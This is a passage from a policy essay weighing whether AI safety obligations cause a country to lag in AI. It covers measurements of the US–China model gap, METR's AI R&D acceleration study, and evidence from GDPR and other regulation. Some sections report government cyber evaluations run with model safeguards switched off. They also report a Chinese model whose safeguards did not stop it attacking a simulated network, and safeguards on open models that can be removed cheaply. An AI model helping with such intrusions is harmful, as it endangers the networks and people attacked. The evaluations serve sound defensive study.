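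Reynolds's argument is strongest against mandatory testing before release and weaker against some other frontier AI legislation. Whistleblower protection in Britain, which the committee also wants, would give an American company little reason to withhold a model. The same is probably true of a duty to report serious incidents that affected British users.

In December Reynolds gave a security reason for not legislating, but that can't explain the bill's original delay, since ministers had been postponing it for almost two years. The reported wish to stay close to Trump suggests that dependence had already influenced them, alongside copyright and fear of losing investment.

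### Rules as leverage

Some people who share the fear of dependence want more regulation because of it. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. If Britain can't build frontier models, control over its own market is one of its few ways to influence the companies that do. The committee lists the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models as one of its ten gaps. A minister who fears losing access could see such a power as protection against that loss.

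Part of the British security establishment also wants testing before release. Days before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for it to become normal practice. She may not have meant that it should be a legal duty, but her position makes it hard to argue that testing sacrifices security for safety.

The committee also argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. British companies could also sell testing and assurance abroad. If the committee is right, safety obligations would speed up adoption at home and make other countries a little more dependent on Britain. But British businesses might just as easily adopt AI because their competitors have, whether or not they trust it.

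The EU has more market power and has already used some of it. When its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a code of practice explaining how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had also kept some of its models that handle images out of the EU since 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, though the main issue was data protection. The threat Reynolds fears is therefore real, but in Europe it has so far meant missing or late products, and no major developer has withdrawn altogether.

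European rules can also help companies that build on foreign models and systems. If a European company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting it to screen patients, the AI Act makes the original supplier cooperate. The Omnibus strengthened this duty, so the supplier must now explain known limitations, provide access for testing and hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance. It can be fined if it doesn't. A small hospital software company would be unlikely to get those terms from Google through negotiation. However, the supplier can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

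Other European rules target dependence directly. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and bars them from charging for it from January 2027. This shows that regulation can make a foreign supplier easier to replace, though the requirement is not a safety obligation. Loosening a safety rule makes a foreign supplier easier to replace only if a European company then builds a good enough alternative.

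Britain would have more leverage if it acted with others. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and the committee wants it to use the position to secure an international convention on AI safety. A convention would address Reynolds's complaint that no country can pass such a law alone, but negotiations between Washington and Beijing could take years. Copying the EU's duties on general-purpose models would be quicker. The big American developers already have to meet those duties to sell in Europe, so they would have little reason to keep a model out of Britain over them. But this would be politically difficult, because a British government would have to follow rules written in Brussels without a vote on them.

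## Can a country's lead in AI be measured, and does it last?

Premise 1 of the falling-behind argument is that a lag in AI is a serious and lasting loss of security. This is hard to test because officials use "lead" to mean at least four things: having the best model, having the most computing power, using AI most widely across the economy, and using it best in the armed forces. A country can rank first in one of these and low in another.

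### Four kinds of lead

The best models are American, but only a few companies make them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against dozens of strong Chinese developers.

The United States is further ahead in computing power, meaning the chips on which developers train and run models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that American capacity would be more than ten times China's if the United States exported no advanced chips. Early in 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the truth might be that the gap between the two countries "is actually widening". His company says it is pushing every chip to its limit just to run its models for customers.

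Countries rank differently on AI adoption. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, ranking the country 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent, although it has no frontier developer. China ranked below the United States, but Microsoft relies on data from its own products and probably misses a lot of Chinese use. Tencent's chatbot alone passed 50 million daily users in China over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, according to Remler.

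American companies increasingly build on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated this with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines) at the price and performance customers want. When an American firm switches to a cheap Chinese model, American adoption of AI may go up while American developers lose a customer. Whether the country has gained or lost ground depends on whether its lead is measured by adoption or by the success of its developers.

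The fourth kind, military use, depends heavily on how well an army can use the models. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026, when those forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Chinese army is buying models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Remler thinks leading Chinese models are already good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning. He expects old software and the difficulty of fitting AI into command structures to slow adoption, even if the models score well on tests. An army that has solved those problems could get more out of a year-old model than a rival that hasn't could get out of a new one.

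Official documents seldom separate these leads. Trump's Executive Order 14179 sets a goal of "global AI dominance" without specifying what America should dominate, and his Action Plan treats faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American technology as parts of a single race. The difference matters for regulation because a rule can affect one lead and not another. A testing law for frontier models might reduce a lead in models, but it would not reduce any country's supply of chips. A rule on hiring software could slow adoption without affecting frontier models.

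### Measuring the gap in percentages

Most published measurements are of the first kind of lead. Abiri's main figure, for how far the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The index used Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. In January 2024 the top American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one, and by February 2025 the difference was 1.7 percent.

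A percentage gap between chess-style ratings doesn't mean much, because the scale has no natural zero. If the site had added 1,000 points to every model's score, both percentage gaps would have been much smaller with the same votes. Only the difference in points predicts which model will win. At the scores of the time, a gap of 9.3 percent was a little over 100 points, enough for the American model to win about 65 percent of direct comparisons. A gap of 1.7 percent was about 23 points, enough to win 53 percent. The gap did narrow a great deal, but the voters were judging which answer they liked, which is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a power company's computer network.

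Abiri also cites two standard tests on which the gap almost vanished during 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and on a mathematics test from 24.3 to 1.6. By then the best models were getting most of the questions right on both tests, so a better model had little room to score higher.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead over China at 2.7 percent in March 2026, after the two countries had swapped first place several times. Bloomberg Intelligence, using other rankings, put the average gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year to mid-2026, falling to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. Stanford's and Bloomberg's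 figures differ by a factor of about four for overlapping periods, so a minister could cite one of them to support a claim that the gap is large or that it is small.

### Measuring it in months

A lag in months is easier to understand. The evaluator measures what a Chinese model can do, then looks up when an American model first did as well.

In May 2026 the American testing centre, then named CAISI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models (CAISI, 2026). It combined results from many tests using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which puts all the models on one scale. A 400-point rise on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

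In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, and that DeepSeek's model scored between American models from August and November 2025. The lag was somewhat longer in simulated attacks with many steps.

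Two more estimates appeared in November. The House committees based theirs on an unnamed American developer's report about Zhipu's newest model. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models further behind.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
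| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| House Homeland Security Committee | November 2026 | Zhipu's newest model, writing code that exploits software flaws | About 5 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models generally | Could reach 9 months |

These estimates cover different models and skills, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But the people who made them had reasons to prefer a particular answer. The House committees want Congress to act against Chinese models, so a small gap helps their case. CAISI belongs to an administration that wants to show America is winning.

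Trends are even less reliable than single estimates, because one new model can reverse them. In June 2026 Remler published a chart of scores on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, under the heading "A Widening Cyber Gap". GLM-5.2 came out the same month, and in July AISI found that the gap was narrowing.

All these methods also compare only models that the public or the testers can use. American companies hold some stronger models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a company spends two months testing a finished model before releasing it, these methods understate its lead by two months. AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, which would have the opposite effect.

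### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to let anyone download it by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and apps in tests by Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. In Arena's general ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. On many other benchmarks it came just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

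A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

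In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the assessment as evidence that the United States still led in frontier AI. But the assessment was preliminary and tested only hacking, so it could not show whether the United States led in anything else. Axios had relied mostly on price and users' rankings of the models. Kimi K3 could easily be close to the frontier on those measures and months behind at hacking.

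The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The public versions have safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker model. The simulated network had no active defenders, but Kimi K3's one success shows that it can break into a small, badly defended network without much human help. Remler had argued the month before that governments should pay more attention to whether a model reaches thresholds like this one than to how it ranks. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous to Americans even if an American model could run a better one.

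### Do leads disappear?

Abiri argues that AI leads disappear too quickly to be worth a permanent loss of safety, partly because costs fall. He reports that the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. A late rival can therefore reach the same level for a small fraction of what the leader paid. He says DeepSeek, for example, matched an OpenAI model after spending $6 million on training, while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million. He concedes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

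Knowledge also spreads beyond the companies that develop it. Developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online that year, and an intruder stole details of OpenAI's work.

Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it, by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. Axios reports that smugglers have also brought restricted Nvidia chips into China.

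All this is good evidence that a Chinese developer can match a particular American model within months, but weaker evidence that the US loses its lead, because by then American developers have usually built something better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in CAISI's results since early 2025, Chinese models' hacking ability has risen steadily but always remained behind. Copying helps a follower keep up but doesn't easily take it past the model it copies. Chips and money also spread less readily than ideas. European developers have had the same published papers and open-weight models as everyone else, and they still trail the US and China.

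A country can therefore lag for years, even though the model that puts its rival ahead changes every few months. Premise 1 depends on how much harm a constant lag of perhaps six months does. That lag could well do little harm in most of the economy, where firms take longer than six months to adopt any new tool.

Diffusion also makes falling behind less worrying. If China took the lead and kept publishing its models, Americans could learn from them as the Chinese have learned from American ones, though Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If theft and copying are shortening America's lead, a law requiring developers to protect their models better would lengthen it.

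### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Abiri is that the recent past may be a poor guide to how long a lead will last. If AI speeds up AI research, as the dominance doctrine assumes, a lead of a few months could widen.

The best evidence so far on whether this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR published in November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and METR was confident that faster growth in training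 compute was not the cause. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

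Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic has research methods that its rivals don't, and would lose some of its lead if those methods leaked.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. She calculates that if compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think, and if the two matter equally, making discoveries two to three times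 as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Better models would then speed up the researchers again. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, this process reaches superintelligence within a year, though an extrapolation this simple could easily be wrong.

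The effect on a rival depends on how soon it gets the same help. Suppose two countries each make one unit of progress a month and one is six months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap grows from six units to 18 within a year. If the follower also doubles its pace when it reaches the level at which the leader did, it stays six months behind but the gap in ability grows to 12 units, so measuring the lag only in months would miss the change.

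METR's study covered one American company and no Chinese ones, so it doesn't show which of these cases applies. Chinese developers can also use AI in their own research, including open-weight models and any American models they can access. But AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and a country with ten times the computing power can run far more of them. This is the strongest reason to think the American lead will grow.

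The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier hasn't visibly grown yet. METR measured an acceleration that began around October 2025, but by July 2026 the best open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier on AISI's hacking tests. This may be partly because the public can't see the fastest progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer in Anthropic's data once its unreleased models are included. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, the gap between released models could keep shrinking while the real gap widens.

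This makes premise 1 much more plausible than Abiri allows, but only for a lead in building models, and only if the acceleration continues and rivals can't share in it.

### What a few months can do in cyber operations

A short lead could also matter even if it never grows, especially in hacking. A government whose model finds a software flaw first can break into a rival's network and leave a hidden way back in. That government may still have access long after the rival's models have caught up.

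Defenders can use a head start as well, by finding and fixing flaws before attackers have tools as good. AISI warns that the shrinking gap gives them less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The report on Zhipu's newest model came in September, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and found the two models comparable at building complete attacks. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If defenders have only five months, a rule that delayed a new model's release by two months would waste much of their head start unless it let them use the model before the public could.

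Many attackers, however, don't need the best model. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A lead of months over China did not prevent the break-ins, and better defences would have made the banks safer whichever country was ahead.

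### A false lag and a real one

Governments have badly misjudged a lag before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Analysts had guessed from what Soviet factories might be able to build, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had made some of the highest guesses. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

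Open-weight models are much easier for a rival to inspect than Soviet missile bases were. But models that companies keep private and military uses of AI are about as hard to observe as those bases were before satellite reconnaissance, so estimates of a lead in those areas deserve the same suspicion as estimates of the Soviet missile force from that time.

Austria did lag behind Prussia in rifles in 1866. Austrian soldiers still loaded theirs through the muzzle, usually standing up, while Prussians had breech-loaders, which they could reload lying down and fire several times as fast. Prussia won the war in seven weeks, helped also by better planning and organisation. The technical lag was short, since Austria began converting its rifles to breech-loaders within a year, but Austria never regained the influence over Germany that it lost in the war.

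Prussia's lead in rifles didn't last either. When it fought France in 1870, the French had the better rifle, but Prussia mobilised faster, had better artillery, and won again.

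## Do safety obligations slow AI developers down?

Premise 2 of the falling-behind argument is that safety obligations cause or worsen a lag. Testing it requires measuring regulatory drag (the time or money a developer spends because of an obligation) and subtracting what the developer would have spent anyway.

How much a safety obligation slows a developer also depends on what else is holding it back, such as a shortage of chips, electricity, capital or researchers. Suppose a company is waiting for a data centre that opens in June. If its staff can write a compulsory risk assessment by May, the company pays for their time but the model isn't delayed. If they can only start the assessment once the model exists, and the company can't sell the model until they finish, each week of assessment delays the release by a week. An inexpensive obligation can therefore cause a longer delay than an expensive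 one.

Measurements like this are rare for AI, and the best studies of regulation and innovation are about other industries.

### What privacy and labour law did to innovation

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU passed in April 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared changes in the number of venture capital deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. Before 2016, the number of deals had followed similar trends in both places. After the law took effect, EU companies got 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, and the fall was similarly large relative to the rest of the world.

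Foreign investors retreated the most. Their deals in the EU fell by about 22 percent, and the average size of those deals fell by about 42 percent. For investors from the company's own country, the declines were 12 and 28 percent. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors knew better how strictly officials would enforce the law. Some of the damage may have been temporary, since the effect was largest in the first six months. Their journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018, when investors knew the law was coming but companies didn't yet have to obey it.

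A comparison of this kind can mistake the effect of some other trouble in Europe in 2018 for an effect of the law. To avoid this, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that depend on it less. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. A general slump would have affected both kinds of industry, so the law probably deterred American investors.

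*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it.

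The app figures are less certain than the investment figures. GDPR applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data, wherever they are, so Janßen and colleagues had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the Play Store around the same time could explain some of the fall. Janßen and colleagues also estimate that consumers will lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, but this loss is a projection from an economic model and has not been observed.

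French labour law provides a different kind of test, because a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate. These firms also responded to growth in their export markets with less innovation than other firms, apparently because they didn't want to grow past the threshold. Aghion and his colleagues calculate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

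The harm, however, was limited to patents for small improvements and did not extend to radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to help it grow well beyond that point.

### Why these results don't carry over to frontier models

These studies show that even well-meant regulation can have downsides. But none of them measured the effects of a safety obligation on AI developers, and the regulations they studied are very different from one.

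GDPR made advertising, a common source of revenue, less profitable. Among the German developers who relied on it, 38 percent said their revenue had fallen. Requiring an AI company to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon doesn't take away its subscribers. GDPR also applies to nearly every business with European customers, including firms with two employees, whereas frontier laws apply to a handful of large companies that can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions of dollars in sales.

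The studies also measure different outcomes. A country could lose thousands of apps and still have the world's best AI model. The results matter more for Europe's hope of replacing foreign suppliers, which depends on start-ups finding investors. Jia and colleagues warn that their findings are hard to generalise even to other privacy laws.

The French firms could avoid the rules by staying at 49 employees, but a developer can't avoid a law on frontier models by training smaller ones and still hope to compete at the frontier. Companies just below a legal threshold might still stay there to avoid the rules, and legislators should probably consider this when they choose one. The finding on radical inventions is slightly reassuring if frontier research resembles them more than it resembles small improvements, but the comparison is limited because setting up a works council is very different from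 evaluating a model.

### Rules that pay for themselves

Some economists think that regulation can make companies more innovative. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that a well-designed environmental standard makes a company examine its own waste. It may then find a better process whose savings offset the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The AI equivalent might be a test for deceptive behaviour that leads a developer to fix a fault its customers would have disliked.

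*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the research and found that environmental rules hurt trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mostly in polluting and energy-hungry industries. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. The rules also led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits didn't seem large enough to cover what the rules cost those companies.

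Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some were positive and others negative, but the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries or regions than in studies of firms, which fits the idea that a rule can cost the companies it covers while helping others, such as makers of cleaner equipment. Cohen and Tubb consider their results consistent with the Porter hypothesis, though the results are equally consistent with regulation usually making little difference.

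Abiri goes much further, arguing that safety rules often speed up innovation. He cites Cohen and Tubb's article as showing that 58 studies found environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation", but their summary gives a different number of studies and reports less consistent results. He also cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato on the small effects and the cleaner technology, but leaves out their conclusion about costs.

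Most of his other examples compare one kind of regulation with another, so they don't show that a company gets to market sooner with a review than without one. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave the regulator more resources. British financial companies that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" got authorisation 40 percent faster than through the usual procedure. These are still good reasons to give an AI regulator enough staff and a fixed deadline.

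Abiri also reports that IBM cut the time needed to clear outside data for use by 58 percent after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. The figure is useful, but it comes from IBM's own account of its management programme. Abiri includes in what he calls early data from AI-specific regulation a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in "digital assets". Those are cryptocurrencies and similar assets, so the survey is not evidence about AI. His claim that investment flows toward regulated markets is also hard to reconcile with what happened to European start-ups after GDPR.

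Abiri's claim that the design of regulation matters is the part of his argument that holds up. His example of bad design is the American banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

### Europe's other handicaps

*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) argues that factors other than strict digital laws explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google or OpenAI. People who believe that regulation holds technology back usually point to Europe, but Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives four other explanations. Different languages, cultures and national laws still divide the European market. European companies depend on loans from cautious banks, while American start-ups have venture capital. European bankruptcy laws punish founders who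 fail, and Europe does too little to attract skilled immigrants.

She doesn't deny that digital laws cost money. Google said that complying with GDPR took "hundreds of years of human time", and the largest American companies had reportedly spent about $7.8 billion in total, an average of $16 million each, by the day the law took effect. Smaller companies spent less overall but more relative to their size. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) notes that she concedes digital rules may sometimes impede innovation.

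Amazon, Google and Facebook were giants long before GDPR, which supports her case. Her opponents reply that Europe already had a privacy law in 1995. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar she quotes, thinks there might have been no Facebook or Gmail if that law had applied worldwide.

Bradford makes a strong case that Europe would trail the United States even with American rules. She doesn't estimate how much of the gap Europe's own rules explain, so her argument is compatible with the findings of Jia and colleagues. The two are also connected, since a law that deters American investors does more damage in a region already short of venture capital.

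Bradford's argument implies that American developers would keep their investors, their large home market and their immigrant engineers if Congress passed a safety law. She concludes that governments don't have to choose between regulation and innovation. That is too strong if it means that regulation never slows innovation, but reasonable if it means that regulation usually has a smaller effect than capital and talent.

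### What the EU's AI Act costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, which together would add between 5 and 9 percent to the price. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, published much higher figures that year. It estimated that the European economy would lose €31 billion over five years and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from scratch. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures objected that many companies already have such a system, and that the think tank had applied costs meant for high-risk systems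 to AI spending in general.

Both sets of figures are forecasts made before the text was final. Nobody can yet check them against companies' accounts, because the EU has since postponed most of the high-risk rules. The forecasts also leave out frontier models, because lawmakers added the chapter on them later.

Surveys mostly show how companies feel about regulation. In 2025, the industry association Bitkom surveyed roughly 600 German companies. Just over half named legal hurdles and uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI, and about as many named a lack of technical know-how. A survey for Amazon the same year found that 68 percent of European businesses had trouble understanding their duties under the AI Act. This confusion could slow adoption, but clearer guidance would help as much as looser rules would. Amazon also has its own reasons to publish such a number.

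Companies may also consider moving abroad for reasons other than safety obligations. Abiri mentions a survey in which 43 percent of British founders were thinking of moving their headquarters abroad. Britain has almost no AI-specific obligations, and the organisation behind the survey pointed to shortages of capital and talent.

Late product launches are easier to measure:

| Product | United States | EU | Wait | Law involved |
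|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | Unclear; Britain waited too |

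These delays are substantial, and European companies that wanted to build on the products lost that time. But the laws behind the delays protect privacy and competition. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and five days later OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time. The Commission could not impose fines for breaching those duties for another year, so the release is weak evidence that the duties cause no delay.

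The study of late and withheld releases that Smith cites allows a rough guess at how much of the EU's 11 percent is due to factors specific to the EU. If Britain's 7 percent reflects data protection and companies' habit of launching at home first, about four points are left for those factors, which include EU competition law.

A late launch in Europe is also different from a slowdown in development. Google's engineers kept improving Bard while Europeans waited for it. The delay reduced Europe's access to AI but had little effect on America's lead in developing it.

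### A few developers and thousands of deployers

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

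Suppose complying took 20 extra employees at $500,000 each, which is probably an overestimate. The $10 million total would be 2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the heavier duties cover, and 0.05 percent for a company that earns $20 billion. The true extra cost is lower, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and test results. Anthropic made this point when it endorsed the bill.

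SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for permission, though one could lose a few days if the report the law requires isn't ready in time. Anthropic had been subject to the law for ten months when METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic might have gone slightly faster without the law, but the law clearly wasn't what limited its pace.

The cost of compliance hardly matters to a frontier developer, though delays might. For most other companies, cost matters more than delay. The AI Act's high-risk rules and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination can affect thousands of deployers, the businesses that use AI for tasks such as sorting job applications. Even a €50,000 bill is significant for a hospital software company with 30 employees. It may decide to do without AI, and if many companies do the same, adoption slows.

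When OpenAI and Google complain about hundreds of state AI bills, they tend not to separate the bills that affect frontier models from the rest. Most have little to do with frontier models, so their number is weak evidence of how much they slow the companies that compete with China. The complaint is fairer for a start-up that sells software in 30 states. It would also be fairer if several large states passed different laws on testing before release, because a developer would then have to wait until it had satisfied the slowest of them.

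### Catching up under Chinese rules

Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones after 2023 while subject to security assessments, registration and content rules that American developers did not face.

Abiri uses China to show both that its developers are regulated and that regulation need not slow anyone down. He says that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, but also that most leading Chinese models passed assessment within weeks. The dates suggest how both could be true. Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, and by 4 September eleven companies had reportedly received approval. So most of Baidu's wait came before the final rules took effect. The assessment seems to have been fairly quick once officials had decided what they wanted.

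Six months is still a serious delay, about as long as the gap between the best Chinese and American models in 2026. It held back Baidu's public release but not its research, though the company missed what it would have learned from millions of users.

China's record shows that a country can catch up in AI while regulating it. The rules may still have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows how fast they would have gone without regulation. These developers also had the advantages of a follower, including published research and American models to copy.

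Chinese controls may even have helped domestic developers by limiting foreign competition. Kawashima cites reports that the government told Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 to stop offering access to ChatGPT on their platforms. That August, more than 100 generative AI apps disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store. Having fewer foreign competitors leaves more customers for Baidu and DeepSeek, which may have offset part of the burden of registration. An American or British testing law that treated every company alike would not give domestic developers this advantage.

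Chinese developers complain mostly about chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the American ban on shipments of advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese executives have good reason not to criticise Beijing in public, so their silence about registration is weak evidence that it doesn't slow them down. But Western measurements of computing power also suggest that chips limit them more than registration does.

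The Chinese rules also deal mainly with forbidden content. A developer can filter a chatbot's answers without knowing whether the model could attack a power grid, and finding that out may take longer than filtering.

### How long did OpenAI's safety tests take?

OpenAI delayed models twice in 2026 because of its own safety tests. No law required the delays, but they give some idea of how long a serious testing requirement could hold a model back.

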